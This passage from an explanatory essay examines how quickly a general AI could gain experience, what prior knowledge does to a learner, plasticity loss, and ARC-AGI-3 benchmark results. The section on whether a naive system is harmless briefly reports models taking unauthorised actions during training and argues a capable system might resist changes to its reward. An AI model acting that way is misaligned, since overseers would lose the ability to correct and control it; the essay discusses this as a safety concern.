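The second commenter also estimated the computing needed, assuming that a person takes 200 million seconds of experience to become more or less adult and that imitating a brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a figure from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Growing up would then take 2 × 10²⁴ calculations. Doing them in five minutes would require about 7 × 10²¹ a second, millions of times more than the fastest computers of the time, which managed about 10¹⁵. The first commenter replied that five weeks would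 still be alarmingly fast and would need only a ten-thousandth of the speed.

Computing is less of an obstacle now, and experience is harder to speed up. The 2 × 10²⁴ calculations are only a tenth of the figure Byrnes gives for training GPT-4. If Kurzweil's estimate is about right, a developer has already paid for enough computing for ten such childhoods, although it took longer than five minutes to run.

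A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has 116,800 waking hours in 20 years (20 × 365 × 16). The table shows how long a machine running day and night would take to get through the same number of hours.

| How the machine learns | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One copy at human speed | About 13 years |
| One copy at 100 times human speed | About 49 days |
| 1,000 copies at human speed, pooling their experience perfectly | About 5 days |
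| 1,000 copies at 100 times human speed, pooling perfectly | About 70 minutes |

Byrnes expects training from birth to adult level to take "maybe a couple weeks". He assumes a speed-up of at least 100 times from faster processing, parallel learning and avoiding human inefficiencies. Fitting a person's 116,800 hours of experience into the 336 hours in two weeks would take a speed-up of almost 350 times. At 100 times, the machine could finish in two weeks only if it needed less than a third of that experience. His estimate is possible, but it depends on how efficiently the machine learns as well as how fast it runs.

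Copies of a learner are unlikely to pool what they learn perfectly. Copies that start out identical will often have similar experiences, so the thousandth may add little. Many lessons also depend on earlier ones. A thousand children who each play with blocks for an hour don't learn what one child learns in a thousand hours, because that child can go on from towers to bridges. It is also difficult to combine what the copies have learned, because each will have changed its weights in its own way, and a change that helps with one task may worsen performance on another. Developers could instead train a single network on records of what all the copies did, but that takes extra time and loses some of the advantage.

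OpenAI Five gathered experience at Dota 2 roughly 54,000 times faster than real time because many copies played at once. But a computer could run the game as fast as the hardware allowed, and the system needed far more practice than any human player gets.

Neither speed nor copying helps when an AI has to wait for something to happen to a particular person. A medical AI learning how one patient responds to a six-month treatment needs the full six months. A thousand copies could follow a thousand patients and learn a lot about patients in general, but they wouldn't learn any sooner how that patient responds. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about new drugs, which still need real-world trials however quickly an AI designs them. They suggest that such delays may be a "natural brake" on how fast AI can improve itself.

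Office work falls in between. Patel guessed that new employees at Sutskever's company take about six months to become productive. A machine that ran 100 times faster could do six months of reading in less than two days, but it would still have to wait for colleagues to answer questions and for slow experiments to finish.

Relying on human teachers would also slow the first system much more than later ones. As the second commenter noted, once some AIs had reached adult level, they could act as partners for new learners and run as fast as the computers allowed. They could replace many conversations with a human teacher, though not the patient in the treatment example.

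How long a new learner would stay naive therefore probably varies greatly with the subject, so a single figure for the whole machine, whether five minutes or 20 years, doesn't mean much. A fast learner might master the rules of a game in hours and a body of written knowledge in days or weeks, but still need months to understand a particular workplace.

### Copying a trained system

Every human doctor has to go to medical school, but a company has to train an AI in medicine only once. It can then copy the trained weights, so every later copy can start with what the first one learned.

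The first hospital to take Sutskever's eager student might have to put up with a beginner. Once that student had learned medicine, the company could send other hospitals copies that already knew it, and few hospitals would want an untrained one. Patel suggested that copies could also learn different jobs at the same time and combine what they learned into a model that could do every job, even if it never redesigned itself. Sutskever thought widespread use could bring very rapid economic growth, but added that the world is large and its parts move at different speeds.

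Some lessons wouldn't be worth copying, because what a system learns about one hospital's staff and routines is of little use in another. The system may also have learned private facts about patients, which the company would have to keep out of the copies it sold.

Developers may also have to train from scratch when they change the design of the network, because the old weights usually fit only the old design. Even then, the new system could learn from the old one's answers and records. It would still go through a naive stage, but with much better training material than its predecessor had.

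Any fault that developers miss in a trained system also goes into every copy they make. If Wang is right that experience can change a system's goals, developers also have to decide when to stop its education and start copying, because a copy made a month later might have different goals.

### Whether a naive system is harmless

Supporters of a baby stage hope that a system that knows little will be easy to manage. That holds only while it still knows little and someone keeps checking how much it has learned.

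It is difficult to check whether such a system is dangerous because a test measures what it can do now, while the danger may depend on what it could soon become able to do. Byrnes points out that an AI that learns continuously might fail to understand something during a test and work it out later. A laboratory could correctly record on Monday that its system knew nothing about breaking into computers, and the system could learn how by Friday. Tests of a model with fixed weights go out of date more slowly, although users can still give it new tools and information.

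A game-playing system can pass through the human range of skill quickly. According to a commenter on the post, one version of AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best Go player to better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. Someone who tested it once a week could have missed the change completely. The commenter also thought that progress through the human range would usually be slower than in this run. People had taken many years to get Go and chess programs through that range, and going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one might take 30 to 300 times as much computing. Makers might get more warning than Byrnes expects, but they would have to test often enough to notice it.

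Byrnes doubts that anyone would have much chance to respond. If training needed only a few chips, tens of thousands of groups around the world could do it, and governments couldn't find them by looking for giant data centres. He expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have finished exploring what they built or released anything. A careful group with a good lead and a well-kept secret could go more slowly, but he thinks that would gain months at best. All this depends on his guesses about how much computing power the first systems would need. If they needed enormous computers, as his commenter expected, governments would have far fewer groups to watch and could find them more easily.

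Ignorance can also cause harm directly. A system that learns by trial and error must be allowed to make errors, and some will affect other people. A health assistant might learn that its advice was bad only after the advice had ruined someone's sleep for a month. Its makers could prevent this by forbidding untested advice, but then it would lose the experience it was supposed to learn from. Practice in a simulation avoids the problem to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

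Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when an AI acts alone for long periods. They argue that learning can also make it safer, because it could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behaviour. Its makers could also correct a badly chosen reward later. For example, if a system rewarded for each paperclip it made began to use up too much of the world's metal, signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward. Correcting the reward works for mistakes that people notice in time and can undo. It also requires a system that doesn't resist the change, and Muehlhauser argued that a capable one would have a reason to protect its goals.

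Dupoux and colleagues see a trade-off between adaptability and control. The more freely a system explores, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to the goals its makers intended. Animals have a similar problem. Evolution favoured those that reproduced, but hunger, play and curiosity drive them from day to day, and these drives can go wrong, as in addiction. A machine that finds novelty rewarding might likewise pursue it at the expense of its task. Dupoux and colleagues suggest that people should be able to audit System M and intervene in it. Since M decides when the machine explores, intervening there would be a sensible way to limit exploration, but inspecting M wouldn't reveal everything that A and B had learned.

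These safeguards would have to be in place well before the system reached the public, because in 2026 developers reported that models still in training or testing had taken unauthorised actions.

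## Whether being general requires starting with little knowledge

Bieger and colleagues reported in 2017 that some AGI researchers deliberately give their designs almost no initial knowledge, because they think knowledge of particular subjects would make a system less general. If these researchers are right, the first general AI will have to begin as something like an infant. Otherwise, its makers could also choose to start it with more knowledge.

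Knowing a lot about one subject doesn't have to make a learner less general. A person who learns French doesn't become worse at learning chess, and will probably find Italian easier. The idea that a general system must start with little knowledge has some intuitive appeal because a chess program full of chess knowledge can't do anything else.

### Why every learner needs assumptions

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning methods by their errors on cases that were not in their training data. He showed, roughly, that for any two methods, the first does better on as many possible problems as the second does. Averaged over all possible problems, no method beats any other, a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

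Suppose, for example, that a learner knows which of nine mushrooms are poisonous and has to judge a tenth. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to label ten mushrooms as poisonous or safe. Only two of them match the nine known answers, one with the tenth mushroom poisonous and one with it safe. If every labelling is equally likely, the learner has an even chance of being right whatever it answers, even if the tenth mushroom looks just like three of the poisonous ones.

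To do better than chance, the learner has to assume something, for example that similar-looking mushrooms have similar effects. Researchers call such an assumption a prior. The term covers whatever a learner assumes or knows before its first observation, whether from evolution, a designer or earlier training.

Even sensible habits depend on a prior. Researchers often choose between methods by cross-validation, which means testing each method on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert points out that a researcher who always kept the worst method would do equally well, averaged over all possible problems. He finds it hard to imagine a scientist working that way, so scientists evidently share an assumption about the world, although nobody has managed to state it precisely.

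A learner with no assumptions would therefore do no better than chance at anything. Even systems that start with almost no knowledge have assumptions built into how they learn.

### Why the theorem allows general intelligence

LeCun and his co-authors draw a stronger conclusion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They use the theorem to argue against definitions of AGI that cover every task a computer could in principle do, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They don't think people are general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is poor at chess by computer standards. People overlook this because they compare him with other people.

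Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answered that people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right. A general system, in the usual sense, has to manage most of the intellectual tasks that people can. Those tasks are a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they are very unusual because they have patterns. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out that if every sequence of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would be no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

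Kolmogorov complexity makes the idea of a pattern precise. It is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given string of 0s and 1s. A short program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses will probably need a program about a million bits long. Patterns are rare among all possible strings, since at most about one string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself.

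Real data are full of patterns, some of which are similar across very different fields. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, rearranged tables of data, including some on airline delays, into the form of images. Networks designed for photographs still favoured correct answers over random ones on these data. Language models gave higher probability to simple sequences of numbers than to complicated ones, and the better versions of GPT-3 did so more strongly. Models with random weights also favoured simple sequences, before any training. So even an untrained network, though it contains no facts, isn't quite the blank notebook that Turing hoped for, because its design already suits a world with simple patterns.

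Wolpert insists that a preference for simplicity is still an assumption. He also warns that regularities in the world help a learner only if they match its assumptions. Both points are correct, but neither rules out a general learner. Such a learner needs a prior that suits the wide range of problems people actually meet, even if that prior is useless for predicting coin tosses.

One example of a search problem is finding the highest point on a map. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint describe exactly when all search methods do equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. For each map in the set, the set must also contain every map made by scrambling its heights. They think the problems people care about are unlikely to meet this condition. On real hills, nearby points usually have similar heights, and a search method that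 uses this fact has an advantage.

### What knowledge does to a learner's range

Every useful learner has a prior, but a detailed prior might still make a learner less general than a vague prior would. A simple example lets us calculate the effect.

A learner has to predict whether a warning light on a machine will be on or off each morning. It has a long list of hypotheses, each of which gives a definite answer for every morning, and one of them is true. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight according to how plausible it seems, and the weights add up to 1. (These weights are different from the weights of a neural network.) Each morning it does three things:

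1. It adds up the weights of the hypotheses that predict "on", and then the weights of those that predict "off".
2. It makes the prediction with the larger total.
3. It looks at the light and crosses out every hypothesis that was wrong.

Suppose hypotheses with 60% of the remaining weight predict "on", but the light is off. The learner has made a mistake, but it can now cross out that 60%. Any mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the learner always goes with the larger total. After m mistakes, at most 2⁻ᵐ of the original weight is left. The true hypothesis is never wrong, so its starting weight, w, is always part of what is left:

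w ≤ 2⁻ᵐ, and therefore m ≤ log₂(1/w)

If the learner starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ hypotheses and no reason to prefer any of them, w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the learner can make at most 1,000 mistakes.

A second learner starts with the same list but studies a large collection of old records before its first morning. The records rule out so many hypotheses that the true one now has 2⁻¹⁰, or about a thousandth, of the remaining weight. From then on, this learner can make at most 10 mistakes.

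The second learner's knowledge has shortened its naive stage without reducing its useful range. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the records, so it can still learn any rule on the list that might be true.

The learner still had to acquire this knowledge from the records. To raise the true hypothesis from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰ of the remaining weight, the records had to remove all but 2⁻⁹⁹⁰ of the original weight. A learner that predicted the records one at a time could have made up to 990 mistakes, and the 10 it could still make afterward bring the total to the same limit of 1,000. Studying the records moves most of the naive stage to a time when mistakes do no harm, much as pretraining does for a language model.

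Misleading knowledge does less damage than one might expect, provided it leaves every possibility open. Suppose a designer favours the wrong hypotheses and cuts the weight of all the others, including the true one, to a tenth. The limit on the learner's mistakes then rises by only log₂(10), or about 3.3.

| What the learner starts with | Weight of the true hypothesis | Most mistakes it can make |
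|---|---|---|
| No relevant knowledge | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| Knowledge from old records | 2⁻¹⁰ | 10 |
| Misleading advice | 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ÷ 10 | 1,003 |
| Certainty that the true hypothesis is false | 0 | No guaranteed limit |

The prior reduces the learner's range only in the last row. If a designer removes a hypothesis from the list, no amount of evidence will bring it back. Similarly, a chess program is narrow because its programmers gave it no way to represent anything except chess. Deleting its chess knowledge would make it worse at chess without making it better at anything else.

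### The ideal general predictor

The example doesn't explain where the hypotheses and their weights come from. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of learning, proposed an answer in 1964. In Solomonoff induction, the hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and each extra bit in a program's length halves its weight. The total weight behind a string x is:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over every program p whose output begins with x

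The predictor chooses whichever of the two possible next symbols has the larger total, as the learner with the warning light did. If a program K bits long generates the events, it has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so by the same argument the predictor will make at most K mistakes. A program of 1,000 bits takes up 125 bytes, about as much as a short text message, but it can generate an endless series of events, and the predictor would make at most 1,000 mistakes over the whole series.

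*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) treats Solomonoff's predictor as proof that general learning is possible in any world with some structure, even if nobody specifies the kind of structure in advance. The predictor begins with no knowledge of any particular subject, but it could begin with some. If it were given an encyclopedia first, it would discard only the programs that didn't fit the text, and it would usually make fewer mistakes about the things the encyclopedia describes.

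The guarantee holds only if the true explanation is among the hypotheses. Solomonoff's list includes everything a computer program can generate, but no computer can carry out the full calculation, so nobody can build the ideal learner. A real learner has limited memory and can consider only a small part of the list.

Lattimore and Hutter also note that the limit on the number of errors doesn't determine when they will happen. A predictor with 10 mistakes left might make them all in the first hour, or one a year for a decade. Even a system that has already learned a lot could therefore make mistakes long after its makers thought it had finished learning.

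Acting is harder than predicting. The learner with the warning light finds out the right answer every morning, whatever it guessed, but a robot that chooses between two bridges learns only about the one it crosses, and it may be destroyed if that bridge collapses. A limit of 10 mistakes helps little if the first one can't be undone. This is a strong reason to give a machine knowledge before it acts, just as evolution gave young salmon an inborn fear of predators.

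### What counts as general on the first day

Ignorance also seems connected with generality because of how some researchers define intelligence. Chollet's measure of efficiency in acquiring skills takes into account prior knowledge, experience and how difficult the tasks make generalising. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses this as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the amount of experience, knowledge and built-in structure the system needed.

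By this measure, the learner that studied the records and the one that didn't are equally intelligent. The first makes far fewer mistakes because it has had more experience, but both use the same method. Its knowledge makes its ability to learn harder to measure, which is why Chollet wants tests to control for knowledge. Similarly, a teacher who wants to find out how quickly a pupil learns languages shouldn't test the pupil on a language they already speak, but speaking it doesn't make the pupil worse at learning others.

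On Chollet's definition, a system that learned efficiently enough could be general on its first run, before it could do anything useful. A trained system would be general at release only if it could still learn.

LeCun holds a similar view. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he quoted a paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget, "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which he co-wrote, argues that a system needs strong assumptions about the world to adapt quickly and should acquire general knowledge from unlabelled data. The two views are compatible, because what people do when they don't know something depends a lot on what else they know.

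*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, casts doubt on the idea that intelligence in the everyday sense comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, suggests why it might not. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because he is good at his work. If a drug stopped the expert from forming lasting memories, people would still call him intelligent.

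In humans, learning and competence nearly always go together, but AI developers routinely separate them, for example by releasing a model with fixed weights.

Drexler argues that general intelligence requires an open-ended ability to develop new abilities, but that the system that develops an ability doesn't have to be the one that uses it. A company could use one system to train others and release only the trained ones. A customer who needed help with Icelandic tax law would receive a system that was already competent in it and might never learn anything else. The company's operation as a whole would be general even if none of the systems it sold were, and it would have no obvious starting point.

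In his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler expects knowledge to move out of a model's weights and into separate stores that people can update. The knowledge available to such a system when it was switched on would depend partly on which stores its owner had connected.

### When training makes later learning harder

The best argument for starting with little knowledge is that real training can go wrong, for example by using too narrow a set of examples. Lattimore and Hutter describe a learner that has to label the 16 possible strings of four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111. The correct label is always the first digit. If the learner sees the answers only for the first eight strings, which all begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always answer 0", and it will get the other eight wrong. A random selection of examples would probably have taught it the right rule.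 A learner that still received corrections could recover after a mistake or two, but a system that had stopped learning would keep making the same error.

Another danger is that a real network has a single set of weights rather than a list of hypotheses, so each new lesson changes the weights that store the old ones. When tasks require conflicting changes to the weights, learning one can make the network worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. LeCun and his co-authors therefore doubt that a system that both predicted how proteins fold and folded laundry could match a specialist at either task. They may be right, but a system can be general without beating every specialist. They also note that some models reduce the problem by sending different inputs through different parts of the network.

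Loss of plasticity is more worrying for a general system. A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new, even if it remembers what it learned before.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) looked for this in language models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Each model trained on five billion tokens of English, then five billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before starting again with fresh samples. This continued for up to 48 rounds, and after each one the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its predictions improved. They discarded the copy afterward, so Vietnamese was always new to the original.

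At first, further training made most of the larger models better at learning Vietnamese. The largest improved by more than 1.5%. But every model eventually began to get worse. The two smallest did so straight after the first round, and one with 83 million weights did so after the seventh. The researchers fitted a formula to the point at which the decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights, and T is the number of five-billion-token blocks of text the model can train on before the decline. Doubling P multiplies T by only about 1.8, so larger models can train on more text before the decline, but not in proportion to their size. For seven billion weights, the formula gives about nine trillion tokens, and the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B stopped well short of that.

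Switching abruptly between languages was not the only cause. Three of the smaller models also declined when trained on a mixture of all eight languages, though one took longer.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), by Springer and colleagues, found a similar problem in larger models. As Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues summarise the results, models with one billion weights responded less well to further training for particular tasks if they had been pretrained on more than two trillion tokens. Models with seven billion weights showed no consistent decline at that point. Springer and colleagues' mathematical analysis suggests that the damage is greatest when the new task differs most from the pretraining. That would be a problem for a general system, which would need to learn most when a task was unlike anything it knew.

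None of this shows that a general AI would do better to start with no knowledge. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues compared each model with itself after the first round, when it had already trained on 40 billion tokens, rather than with an untrained network. They call the effect relatively small, and their figure for seven billion weights extrapolates the formula to a model over 20 times larger than any they tested. The larger models did best when they started Vietnamese after several rounds of other languages.

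The results suggest that a company can't keep training the same network forever. In one layer of the model with 53 million weights, more than 95% of the units had become nearly inactive. No single change of this kind explained the decline in every model, so researchers don't yet know what to repair. They have proposed resetting inactive units, adding noise to the weights or stopping the weights from growing too large. These methods aim to restore a network's ability to learn without erasing everything it knows.

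A developer could also restore a copy saved before the decline began. That would be easy in the laboratory, but much harder for a system that had been learning from its users for years, as Silver and Sutton propose, because the older copy would have no information about them.

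## How current models cope with what is new to them

A language model can be released with broad knowledge but no information about a particular game, office or customer. How naive this makes it depends on how much experience it needs to handle the new situation and whether it retains what it learns. The most detailed measurements come from games that models have not played before.

### Games without instructions

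ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games built by the ARC Prize foundation, which shares Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The foundation reserves 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition.

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or selects a cell, and sees what has changed. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) describes one public game, a maze in which stepping on a switch changes a symbol on the other side of the screen. The player has to notice the connection. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine the lessons of earlier ones.

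The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on a few basic ideas that people grasp without schooling, for example that objects persist, that a shape has an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals.

Ten members of the public tried each game without training, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system's score for that level is:

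level score = (human baseline ÷ number of actions the system took)²

The maximum score is 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score nothing, and later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so thinking time between moves doesn't affect the score.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a modest human figure, but one would expect a low average because a game was kept if only two out of ten people solved it.

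### Eight months of scores

The scores rose from almost nothing to almost perfect between March and November 2026.

| Date | Model | Score | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official setup at launch |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official setup |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official setup |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |
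| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The March figure, taken from the April version of the foundation's paper, was the best of any leading model at launch. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines what information the model gets on each turn. The two Astra results come from the same model with different harnesses, so they don't show improvement over time.

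The November results are in ARC Prize's *Results*, which also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't include the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 matches Astra's Provider Adapter score, so comparing the November scores with 99.9% is safer than comparing them with 62.7%.

Some recent models still do very badly on tasks that are new to them. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% on the older ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-1 shows the test-taker several worked examples of a pattern to apply to a new grid, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to produce the examples by trying things. Part of the difference in scores may come from the harness.

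### Memory within a game

Under the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarised the record when it grew too long, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

These features mattered more than how much reasoning the model did. ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings, from no extra reasoning to the maximum. With the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting.

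OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with the less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI used the same weights but kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

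Under the official harness, Sol lost its reasoning after every move and had to work from brief notes. It might therefore have looked slow to learn when the real problem was forgetting. The same problem probably explains much of the gap between Astra's scores.

OpenAI concludes that tests should use the settings customers use. ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific features made comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's model through an outdated interface. If it had, the July scores for Sol and Opus 5 weren't a fair comparison. ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses, though it still believes a future AGI should manage with the Standard one.

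Results with the Provider Adapter are better for predicting how a model would do on its first day at work, because an employer would have little reason to turn the memory features off. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Previously, ARC Prize had expected models to need more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

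Astra used actions efficiently but cost more per game than the human testers. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Recognising what is on the screen

A model may also fail at a new game because it can't make sense of what it sees. Banwait tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in four setups on the first level of the maze game, which people finish in about 10 actions. When the model received the grid as a table of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never reached the goal. With a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. A description of the layout reduced this to 12 actions, and permission to write small programs reduced it to 6.

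On a harder level, the model ran out of actions before finishing when it had only pictures. When Banwait also told it what each object was and how the game worked, it finished in six actions. Banwait concludes that the model could plan well enough and had failed because it misperceived the game.

The first comparison supports this better than the second, because the explanation on the harder level revealed the rules that a player is meant to discover. Banwait ran the four-way comparison only once, so the exact counts mean little. The foundation takes the opposite view of perception in its paper, because Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when researchers added a strategy program. On another game, the same model scored 0.0% with and without the program, so the program evidently helped with some games and was useless for others.

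Banwait's own system, Sarbloh, separates what a player can tell by looking from what it has to find out by acting. Ordinary code works out the positions, shapes and connections of objects, and a language model then plans and tests ideas. On 23 games that Banwait had not used to design it, the code always reconstructed the grid correctly, but when it guessed the purpose of objects from a single screen, it was right only 6% to 50% of the time. Sarbloh therefore labels these as guesses and suggests a quick test for each.

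Similarly, a person in an unfamiliar factory can see that a lever is red and next to a door, but can't tell whether pulling it would open the door or stop the machines.

Sarbloh ran a freely available model on a single graphics processor and had nine hours to play all the games. It scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. An early version had scored at most 0.27 on them, and the first interim winner had scored 1.21. Yet Sarbloh had solved 143 of the 183 levels in the public games. The score and the number of levels solved are different measures, but the results suggest that a system can look far more adaptable on games its designer could study.

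### Learning from the current input

Astra improved at each game through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from material in the current input, without any change to the model's weights. For example, a model told that "blick" means a red cup and "dax" a blue one can identify which cup is the dax, although those meanings were not in its training data.

A model's prediction depends on its weights and on everything in its input:

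prediction = f(weights, input)

Unlike training, in-context learning changes only the model's input, not its weights. As the model processes the sentence about the cups, it calculates internal numbers that depend on that sentence and affect the words that follow. The software discards those numbers when the conversation ends, so the information about a "dax" does not carry over to the next one.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of input. One screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells. At one token per cell, the 65,000 tokens that Olmo 3 accepts would hold fewer than 16 screens. Compaction works around this limit by replacing a long record with a summary, but the summary can leave out a detail that later matters. For example, it might include the rule that red switches open doors but omit that one red switch did nothing.

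In-context learning is quick because it draws on what the weights already store. A model needs far more experience than a child does to acquire that background.

### Children and models

English-speaking children hear very roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, or about 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, that is about 4.4 trillion words, over 50,000 times as many as a 12-year-old who has heard 84 million.

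Olmo 3 also learned computer code, university mathematics and far more facts than a 12-year-old knows, so the ratio doesn't measure how efficiently each learns English. The Pythia models began to favour correct word forms within 100 million tokens, which is close to the amount of language a child receives, but they needed far more text to learn facts.

BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. Entrants may train a model on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category, and the organisers test the models on grammar and on understanding short texts. In the first year, the winning entries did better on these tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants trained their models on simple text before difficult text, as one might teach a child, but most of these attempts helped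 little.

In 2024, the second year, the best entry learned from text both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. No entry that learned from pictures as well as words beat the organisers' own models. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher, since a model can go through the same text many times, unlike a child, who hears most sentences only once. For 2025 the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text.

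BabyLM suggests that models don't need trillions of words to learn grammar. It doesn't show that they learn as a child does, because even the winning models could not run an errand or talk sensibly about one.

Evolution did give the child a head start, as Zador argued and as people often reply to such comparisons. This inheritance can help a child learn a language, but it doesn't supply the vocabulary. A genome contains no English words, and a baby adopted from another country learns the language of its new family. Children also see, touch and act on the things people talk about, which gives them evidence that a word count doesn't include.

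An adult tester and Astra both came to the games with a great deal of preparation, and Astra needed fewer actions. Models seem to be very inefficient at acquiring their first general knowledge, but the best of them can then learn a small new task efficiently.

### Learning that lasts

Models retain very little of what they learn after release. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Researchers have tried to help models retain more by updating their weights or by storing new knowledge outside the model.

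In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model with seven billion weights read a short passage, write study notes, and train on the notes. The model then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Before any of this training, it had answered about 33% correctly, and training on the passage itself made almost no difference. After it had learned by reinforcement to write useful notes, training on them raised the figure to 47%. But as it trained on notes for one passage after another, it did worse on the earlier ones.

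Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues measured this kind of forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, also from 2025. They trained a model on a series of new facts and then retested it on an older set of general-knowledge questions. The result depended on which weights the training could change:

- When it could change all of them, the score on the older questions fell by 89%.
- When it could change only a small added set, a common method called LoRA, the score fell by 71%.
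- When it could change only the parts of a special memory layer that were most relevant to the new facts, the score fell by 11%.

The model learned the new facts roughly as well with the third method as with the others. Lasting learning therefore need not cause forgetting on the scale of the first result. However, the experiment used a fairly small model and simple facts, while a worker also has to learn skills, habits and exceptions over months. A separate problem, raised by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' language experiments, is that a network may gradually become worse at learning anything new.

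Keeping knowledge in a separate store avoids both problems because the weights don't change. Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (August 2026) described agents that wrote manuals to pass on what they had learned. An agent built on GPT-5.6 scored 100%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using manuals that GPT-5.6 had written.

The company reported these results itself, and they come from public games that anyone can study in advance. The foundation reports in its paper that a program can score 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. So the Gemini result doesn't show that the model could have worked out the games for itself, though it does illustrate how quickly a model can use another's experience once someone has written it down.

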